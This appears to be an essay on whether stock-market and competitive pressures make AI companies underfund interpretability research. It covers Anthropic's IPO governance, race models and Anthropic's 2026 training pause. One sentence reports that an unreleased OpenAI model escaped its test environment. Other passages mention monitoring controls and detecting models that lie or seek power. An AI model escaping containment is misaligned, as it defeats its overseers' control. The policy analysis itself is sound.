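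| Company | Listed since | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | August 2004, as Google | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half |
| Meta | May 2012, as Facebook | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Seven founders, with 50.1% on general matters, though a trust elects most of the board |
| OpenAI | Not listed | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the board |

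In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns made this an "ill-advised moment to go public" and that the company felt no pressure to do so (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each, while the public can buy shares with one vote or, at Alphabet, none. With ten votes a share, someone who owns just over 9% of a company can outvote everyone else. Technology companies commonly use such arrangements to protect founders from shareholder pressure, as The Next Web notes in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. When Google went public, its founders told investors that they would sacrifice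 short-term results for long-term gains and would not issue earnings forecasts.

### How Anthropic is governed

An American company must file a registration statement before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who said that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's 2022 offer even if they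 had distrusted him, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer. However, the duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much research they must fund, and a board that halved the interpretability budget could probably still argue that it had struck a balance.

A single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders a fixed 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they keep their majority however many new shares the company sells. If the other shares carry 100 million votes, for example, the founders' share carries about 100.4 million.

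Another special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a class of directors who make up a majority of the board, but it doesn't fully control that majority. According to Ortutay, the trust alone elects three of the seven directors, and shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The committee can refuse and leave the choice to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. Before the listing, the trust filled four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

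Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. The trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, thinks this structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns but would concentrate power in a few hands. That protection depends on the founders wanting the research.

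### The pressures that remain

In Stein's model, managers may care about the current share price because they fear a takeover, need to raise money or plan to sell their own shares. Anthropic's structure nearly removes the fear of a takeover, since nobody can buy control without the founders' agreement. It does much less to reduce the pressure that comes from raising money or selling shares.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion and its cash at the time of filing at $131 billion. Share sales in November added about $117 billion after fees (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The remaining $550 billion or so will have to come from revenue, loans or further share sales as the bills come due over the years. Suppliers provide some of the finance. Google bought about $10 billion of shares. This reduced the further financing that Anthropic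 could request from Google, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares and offers loans to help Anthropic pay for the equipment.

A company that plans to sell shares has a reason to care about their price even if its founders cannot be outvoted. Suppose that interpretability research costs a company $500 million a year, and investors, who see only total profit, mistake the lower profit for a permanent weakness in the business. If they value the company at 30 times its profit, they will undervalue it by $15 billion. If the company is really worth $1.5 trillion and sells $100 billion of new shares, it would give the buyers shares worth nearly $1 billion more than they paid, about twice the annual cost of the research. The founders and the other existing owners would bear that loss.

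A company's mission might also raise its cost of capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A higher cost of capital reduces the value of a project more the later it pays off, even when managers are patient.

Employees own shares too, and the value of those shares can change quickly. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Shares worth $10 million at the end of that first day would be worth less than $6 million at a market value of $1 trillion. Researchers who plan to sell have a reason to want good news soon, and those who have sold can afford to leave, as some of the best inventors did at the newly listed companies Bernstein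 studied. The employees who might have to settle a dispute over the seventh director will therefore often have their own money at stake. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal interest in the share price, although a higher price would mean more money for their causes.

So far investors seem to care more about Anthropic's growth than its profit. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets still lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4% after the results. Adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, or 11% of revenue. Cancelling research that cost $500 million a year would have raised that quarter's profit by about 7% but added nothing to revenue. A manager under pressure to show growth therefore has more reason to move the researchers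 and their computers to the next product than to save the money.

### Whether the safety commitments will survive

Several critics doubt that Anthropic's structure will withstand market pressure. Tangermann (2026) predicts in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the company will serve its shareholders first, and relays interviews by The Verge. In one, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, expected little from the trust because it does not control daily decisions. A former employee doubted that it had any meaningful power. Ann Lipton, a law professor, said that the founders and the trust hold the power, so outsiders can only choose whether to trust them to balance society's interests. Her description fits the filing better than Tangermann's prediction does, because ordinary shareholders cannot force the founders to put profit first.

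Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Nolan reports that, according to former employees and others who know the company, Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as its staff has grown past 5,000. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety and remains true to its original vision. Mowshowitz thinks the registration statement played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because Anthropic wanted investors to see it as a normal business.

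Most of this dispute concerns whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous model. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and another officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose much of the risk. Outside investors can enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. If half the shares of a $1 trillion company counted, the required stake would be worth $50 billion. Sharma advises boards to work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost and to make sure the company could afford it.

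A slow reduction in fundamental research would be much harder to stop than a reckless release. It requires no risk report, and outsiders might not notice it because companies do not publish what they spend on interpretability. The trust could object by replacing directors, but Gadinis doubts that it could always remove a majority. He expects Anthropic to face more questions from investors and disclose more if it is listed, but this would help only if some investors asked about research.

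### What spending on data centres shows

AI companies' spending on data centres is the best evidence against premise 3. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to $91 billion in 2025, and Meta's from $28 billion to $72 billion. In early 2026, both said they would spend far more that year. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors who cared only about the next quarter would not have bought the shares.

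Advocates of public funding can reply that investors understand what a data centre is for, since customers already pay for computing capacity and lenders can value the equipment. Nobody can make a similar forecast of what a theory of how networks store concepts will earn. The accounting rules that Terry described also favour equipment over research. This advantage is weaker for AI chips than for buildings, because companies usually spread the cost of chips over only five or six years. It also matters less for a company that rents its computers, because the rent for training a new model reduces profit as the work goes on.

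Investors' patience with data centres may also be weak evidence of patience with research, because chips pay off much sooner. For example, $100 might buy either chips that earn $30 a year for five years or a research project that earns $300 in ten years.

| Discount rate | Value today of the income from the chips | Value today of the income from the research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $114 | $116 |
| 12% | $108 | $97 |
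| 15% | $101 | $74 |

At a discount rate of 10%, the chips and the research are both worth paying for. At 12% or 15%, a company would buy the chips but not fund the research, even if its investors understood both perfectly. Enormous spending on chips therefore shows that companies are not extremely impatient, but their discount rates could still be too high for fundamental research.

Meta's experience partly supports the advocates' reply. In October 2022 its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day after it forecast higher spending, and the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter calling for cuts to staff and capital spending. Within weeks Meta announced 11,000 job cuts. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Meta had disbanded a small team that used AI to predict the structure of proteins, as it turned towards AI that could make money. Capital spending dipped that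 year, then more than doubled in two years. So the share price can influence even a founder whom nobody can outvote, and basic science may suffer as a result. Yet Zuckerberg kept funding virtual reality, which lost more than $10 billion a year, even though many investors disliked it, so a founder with enough votes can evidently protect the long-term projects he cares about.

Listed companies can fund basic science. Alphabet has worked on quantum computers for more than a decade, and it paid for the protein research at Google DeepMind that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Investors may also understand the purpose of interpretability more easily than advocates suppose. Anthropic warned them that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned those models are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk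 factors include human extinction*). A shareholder who takes that warning seriously has a commercial reason to want better ways to look inside a model.

### The years before the listing

Much of the interpretability research at AI companies was done at firms with no listed shares. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and it published its work on sparse autoencoders years before it sold shares to the public. If it spent too little on interpretability in those years, quarterly reporting was not the cause, though anticipation of a listing might have had some effect towards the end. It is also unclear whether the listing influenced the change in priorities that Anthropic's interpretability team announced in December 2026, since a decision made within weeks of the listing could have originated long before.

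Unlisted companies still have to please investors. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut its targets to no more than $20 billion and $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected. By early December it had raised only about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Pressure from private investors could shorten a company's horizon as much as a stock market does, which may be why the private companies in the survey by Graham and colleagues gave much the same answers as the listed ones. Because this pressure comes from the need for money, making listed companies report less often would not relieve it.

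Google DeepMind, whose parent company is listed, built *Gemma Scope* and gave it away. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic and led its interpretability research, did some of his best-known early work at Google. If quarterly reporting were the main obstacle, Google DeepMind should have done noticeably less interpretability research than its unlisted rivals, and it does not appear to have done so. A comparison of three laboratories cannot settle the matter, but it does not support the idea that a listing makes the difference.

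Quarterly pressure could plausibly explain some caution about slow research at Alphabet and Meta, and perhaps at Anthropic from now on. It cannot explain a shortfall across the whole industry, because some companies have no quarterly results to defend. Anthropic gave a different reason when it loosened some of its safety commitments before the listing. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, largely accepted that reasoning.

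## Competition between AI companies

Premise 4 holds that competition diverts researchers and computing power from interpretability to whatever helps a company win. Kaplan gave a version of this argument when he explained that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead. The premise depends on what AI companies compete over, because competition can have the opposite effect when safety is part of what customers buy. In Tsoy's market, competing firms generally spent more on safety than would have maximised the industry's profit.

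### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies each have a fixed number of researchers. Each company can keep all of them on capability research, which makes its model better at tasks, or move some to interpretability. If only one company moves researchers, its model falls behind and it loses customers to the other. The table shows the two companies' profits in billions of dollars.

| | B invests in interpretability | B does not |
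|---|---|---|
| A invests in interpretability | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A does not | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B invests, A earns $3 billion by investing and $4 billion by not investing. If B does not invest, A earns nothing by investing and $1 billion by not investing. Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by not investing, and the same is true for B. Neither invests, so each earns $1 billion, although each would have earned $3 billion if both had invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing Stein's managers. A promise to invest would not help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

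Now suppose some customers prefer a model whose maker can explain how it works. If only one company invests, it takes customers worth $2 billion in profit from the other.

| | B invests in interpretability | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A invests in interpretability | A 3, B 3 | A 2, B 2 |
| A does not | A 2, B 2 | A 1, B 1 |

A now earns $1 billion more by investing, whatever B does. Both companies therefore invest, and each earns $3 billion. In the first table, a company gained $1 billion by not investing, so the dilemma disappears if the customers who would switch are worth more than $1 billion.

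In the second game, both companies keep investing because they fear losing business if they stop. Since both invest, no customers switch, so an outsider might miss this incentive and conclude that interpretability wins no business.

The game also assumes that a researcher who works on interpretability is unavailable for other work. A company that could easily hire more people would fund both kinds of research whenever each paid for itself. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for resources that a company cannot quickly increase by spending more, such as experienced researchers and advanced chips.

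### How to tell the two cases apart

The best evidence would come from a company that changed its interpretability work while its rivals did not. If it expanded the work and lost customers because its models fell behind, that would suggest the first game. If it gained customers who gave interpretability as a reason, that would suggest the second. Managers' responses to a rival's better model would also help distinguish the two, since managers have reason to move researchers off interpretability in the first game but might add some in the second.

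Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that commercial competition can drive a "race to the bottom", but says that a "race to the top" can counteract it. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media, though less often.

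If Amodei is right, interpretability could be worth funding for the researchers it attracts, even if no customer cared about it. But he has an obvious interest in this account, since it justifies his company's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. He also argues that Anthropic's position at the frontier leads rivals to race on capability as well as safety.

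Companies' attitudes to regulation may also indicate which game they are playing. In the first game, both companies would gain $2 billion from a law that made them invest, while in the second the law would change nothing. Amodei wants legislation, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal for slowing AI development. That fits the first game, but the proposal concerned the pace of development and outside oversight, not interpretability budgets. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and a leader may like rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

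### Races that produce too much research

Economists have studied races mainly as a cause of too much research. In a simple model, several firms compete for a $900 million prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

| Number of firms | Each firm spends ($m) | Total spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 450 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 |
| 5 | 144 | 720 |

When AI companies race each other, much of their spending only offsets what their rivals spend. If every firm halved its budget, each would have the same chance of winning. The business-stealing effect is similar, because part of what a firm gains from a new product is profit its rivals lose. The race gives firms no incentive to fund research that does not improve their chance of winning, however valuable it might be to society.

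In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury analysed a race in which firms that spend more tend to make a discovery sooner, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. He found that adding rivals makes each firm spend less but brings the discovery forward. Together, the firms spend more than would be best for society. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that an industry can spend too much on research and still make too little progress, because firms duplicate each other's work.

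These results weaken the case for interpretability funding less than they appear to. The firms in Loury's model overspend partly because the model has no spillovers, so the winner captures the full value of the discovery. Even if AI companies overspend on capability, they may neglect research that doesn't help them win.

### Racing at the expense of safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its system would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

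A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team receives 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice follows in three steps:

1. The leader has an advantage of Δ over the second team and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ.
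2. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e).
3. The second team holds back only if the second payoff is at least as large as the first, which requires s to be no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its advantage is larger than e.

Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.3. If losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If losing is half as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

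Extra teams make the race closer. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead by an average of a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When e is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and his co-authors also concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

This model of competition fits interpretability research well only when the research slows a company down. A method that finds faults in an AI model more cheaply, like some of Goodfire's, could both improve safety and speed up development, so a company trying to win would have no reason to drop it. Safety and speed conflict more when the research is slow, theoretical work that uses the same researchers and chips as the company's next AI model.

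### The number of competitors

More competition does not always lead to more innovation. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared competition and patenting among British firms from 1973 to 1994. They found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

They explained the pattern by two opposing effects. When firms are level, competition cuts the profit from staying level, which makes getting ahead more attractive. When one firm is well behind, fierce competition reduces what it would earn from catching up, so it may give up trying. As competition intensifies, more industries end up with one leader and discouraged followers. The pattern may not hold everywhere, as in 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a slightly negative relationship in American data.

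Amodei says that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Aghion's reasoning, they should innovate intensely to get ahead of each other. But his study measured innovation by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. It did not test whether competition moves researchers from fundamental work to product work, so total innovation could rise while the fundamental research that advocates care about falls.

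A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes closer to that question. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that, in this model, splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This may happen because each of several equal companies gets the full benefit of improving its own chance of winning, but only its share of the benefit of making the whole industry safer. In the $900 million race, a single company would gain nothing from extra speed because it would have no rivals. If total spending on speed stays the same, the reward for speed relative to safety is twice as high with three equal companies as with two, and four times as high with five.

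### Why companies race so fast

Gan tries to measure how much of AI companies' hurry comes from competition. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three, and a company that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

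The three companies finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common rule that gives them the best joint outcome. Slower progress reduces the danger because safety knowledge has more time to build up. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the companies race and 4.1% under the common rule.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which adds up month by month. A total of about 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce this total by 0.083. Gan then asks how large the reduction would have to be before a company agreed to wait:

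| Reason not to wait | Reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay |
|---|---|
| The company prefers to receive its profits sooner | 0.0025 |
| It also counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds | 0.0075 |
| It also fears losing the prize | 0.083 |

The second figure is three times the first because three companies share the loss from a catastrophe. This part of the problem is an externality like the one in premise 2, except that the harm falls on other AI companies. These two reasons explain less than a tenth of the haste, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest.

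Gan's estimate of how much competition affects the chance of catastrophe depends on the order of the calculation. Removing competition first eliminates more than 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders, competition explains 65% of the gap. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's contribution is therefore whatever the other two reasons leave unexplained, including any haste that comes from managers' pride or from their underestimating the danger. If the takeoff at racing speed lasted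 less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce the assumed spending.

For interpretability, the model's most important assumption is that every company devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety. The model therefore can't show that competition makes companies choose too little safety research. It also leaves out profits from customers during the race, so safety can't win business, as it can in the second game.

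In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe while racing from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller improvement than the common rule achieves. One reason is that Gan assumes half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half has diminishing returns. Five times the computing power therefore produces only about 1.6 times as much learning. If this is roughly right, time matters more than the safety budget, and public money for interpretability would do little to offset a race. But nobody knows how quickly returns to safety research diminish, and a breakthrough in interpretability could have a much larger effect than the formula allows.

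### Whether companies could hold each other to a slower pace

Companies that compete for years might cooperate without a law, because each can punish a rival that breaks an understanding. Suppose the two companies in the first game play it every year, and each invests in interpretability until it finds that the other has stopped. A company that stops earns $4 billion a year instead of $3 billion until the other notices, and $1 billion a year after that. If detection takes one year, both will keep investing if they value a dollar of next year's profit at least a third as much as a dollar of this year's. If detection takes five years, they must value it at least about 80% as much.

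Most companies would meet even the second condition, so repeated competition could in principle solve the dilemma. Defection would be hard to detect, though, because companies do not publish how many researchers work on interpretability. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied a related problem in 2026, in which two firms that share a risk of disaster choose how fast to advance. According to Gan's summary, they found that the firms race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

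This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that knowledge of rivals increased the danger. The results probably differ because of how often the companies compete. In a single race, a leader that knows its advantage is small will cut safety to protect it. In a long rivalry, companies can respond to each other's actions, so information helps them enforce restraint.

Punishment also requires that the race continue, because a company whose rival gained a permanent lead would have no later round in which to respond. Anthropic made this point in June 2026 when it warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). The more AI companies believe that the next few years will decide the winner, the less they can rely on repeated competition to protect slow research.

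### What Chris Olah said about the companies' incentives

In May 2026 Chris Olah, then the head of Anthropic's interpretability research, acknowledged the competitive pressure on AI companies in a speech at the Vatican, where Pope Leo XIV was presenting an encyclical on AI. He said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works within "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Wagman 2026). He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition (Tech Jack Solutions, *The Incentive Problem in Frontier AI*). He said that people at the companies would always feel the influence of those incentives, however sincere their intentions, and that it was therefore "enormously important" to have attentive critics outside the companies (Olah 2026).

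Olah's remarks are good evidence that competitive pressure affects even a company with a stated public purpose. He did not say that competition had taken resources from interpretability, though he was well placed to know whether it had. His remarks also support the case for outside scrutiny more directly than the case for outside funding. The pressure to stay at the research frontier could help interpretability if companies want to lead in that field too.

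### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced restrictions on its own work that would make little sense if competition left it no choice. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on the pause in releases, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the staff moves. The main terms are:

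| Activity | What Anthropic decided |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | No release until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Initial training of the next model | A delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limits on its use during further testing and work on monitoring and controls |
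| Use of a new frontier model in research on its successors | A trial waiting period of 14 days |
| Staff | More than 100 additional employees to move from model-building teams to safety and security |

The six-week delay applies to training. The pause in releases is separate, depends on the classifiers and has no fixed end, although some news reports merged the two. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

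It is hard to judge how much the pause sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a false pause announced so publicly. The waiting period Amodei proposes for the whole industry is modest, at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

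ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which would add about $160 billion to a company worth $1 trillion. The rise does not show that the pause made Anthropic more valuable, because investors may also have been excited by rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure from the stock market prevents a company from bearing any cost for safety.

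Anthropic was also not the only company restraining itself, and a pause puts a company at less of a disadvantage when a main rival has recently lost time too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most powerful models in September and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

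The episode therefore counts against the strongest version of premise 4, in which competition leaves companies no freedom. It fits a weaker version, in which a leading company can exercise limited restraint but will not give up its position. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and wants government to set a pace for everyone. In Gan's model, rivals slow only partly when one company holds back, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

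The staff moves are the most relevant to interpretability because they reverse the choice in the two-company game. They show that managers can move scarce researchers away from capability work when they consider the risk serious enough. But according to Nolan, the earlier moves were to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The alignment work could include interpretability, though much of the rest is protection that Anthropic needs before it can train or release its next model.

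## What companies fund, and the turn to nearer-term interpretability work

No leading AI company publishes what it spends on interpretability, so outsiders have to judge the effort by counting people and papers. These counts can't show whether additional research would be worth more than it costs (premise 5). The researchers' choices are more informative. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from a long-term programme towards work they expect to be useful sooner.

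### People, money and papers

The field is small but has grown quickly. In a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin said mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers worked on "pragmatic" interpretability, the more practical kind that Google DeepMind now favours.

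Suppose a company employs 60 interpretability researchers at $1 million each and spends as much again on their computing power, for a total of $120 million a year. If the company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion every quarter, that would be less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Even a share this small would be the right amount if a 61st researcher would add less value than he or she cost.

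Head counts are also a poor guide to what the researchers do. Google DeepMind's team used to study models' internals to understand them. It now accepts projects that either use internals or aim at understanding, which could include using internal activity to control a model without understanding it, or trying to understand a model just by reading its written reasoning. A team that changes this way can keep all its staff while doing much less of the research that advocates want to fund.

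In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They searched OpenAlex, a free research database, for terms such as "language model", and added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI because OpenAlex has none from Anthropic. With help from an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. For much of the analysis, they divided credit for each paper and its citations among institutions by authorship, so OpenAI received half the credit if two of a paper's four authors worked there.

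The companies contributed to 383 of the safety papers and the universities to 795. Safety made up a slightly larger share of the companies' output (15% to 18%, depending on how one reads the totals) than of the universities' (12% or 13%). The companies' papers on generative AI received about 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities'. The paper totals cover all safety research, so they don't show how much of it was interpretability. They also exclude research the companies didn't publish.

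Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives distort corporate research, but they don't think interpretability suffers. They found that companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release and neglect the harm that products do in use. Their example is Anthropic, which announced interpretability work while also reporting that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud and to develop malware. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial uses, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. University researchers, who have no product to protect, therefore neglected these topics almost as much, perhaps because they lack data on how people use AI products.

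Anthropic's *Research*, the company's index of its own work, provides a more recent count. In December 2026 it listed 232 posts from seven teams, including 35 on interpretability (15%) and 50 on alignment. The index counts a short note the same as a year's work, so these figures show little more than that Anthropic regularly publishes interpretability work.

### The case for expecting a high return

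Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, makes the best-known case for the research. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which would very probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses in its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again to check whether the change had worked. He also expected the research to produce things a company could sell, such as the explanations that mortgage lenders need.

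Amodei acknowledged that much remained to be done. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can be useful in an investigation, though the fault was artificial.

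His timetable matters for premise 5. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach the standard of an MRI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a nearer goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

Amodei concluded that everyone should work faster, but the same dates can also be a reason to drop slow projects. Suppose AI is equally likely to become dangerously powerful at any time in the next ten years, and a method is useful only if it is ready before then. A method that takes seven years to develop has a 30% chance of being ready in time, while one that takes 18 months has an 85% chance. The slow method would have to be nearly three times as valuable to justify the same cost. A government with the same beliefs would make the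 same calculation, so a company that prefers the quick method for this reason is not being short-termist.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. If he is right about its commercial value, the research could easily be worth funding from society's point of view, but companies would have a good reason to pay for much of it.

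### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to this kind of optimism a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can explain a model that takes up terabytes in terms short enough for a person to grasp. They think an explanation that short would probably leave out much of what determines the model's behaviour. Scientists who study other complex systems, such as the weather, look for large-scale patterns rather than trying to follow every molecule.

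They also point to a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one case, Google DeepMind researchers spent months working out how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, chose the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Their explanation only partly held when they changed the letters that labelled the answers.

The argument from complexity is not decisive. Partial explanations are often useful, and AI agents can now carry out some interpretability investigations, so one person may not need to understand the whole explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott would still look inside models, but they prefer to begin with patterns spread over many neurons, which researchers can find and adjust without tracing every connection. Their argument therefore supports moving money from one branch of interpretability to another, but not reducing funding for the field as a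 whole.

### Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

The most damaging evidence came from researchers who had worked on the older programme. Sparse autoencoders had spread quickly between laboratories, and Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving them. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on that team reported testing whether the method helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' chatbot prompts.

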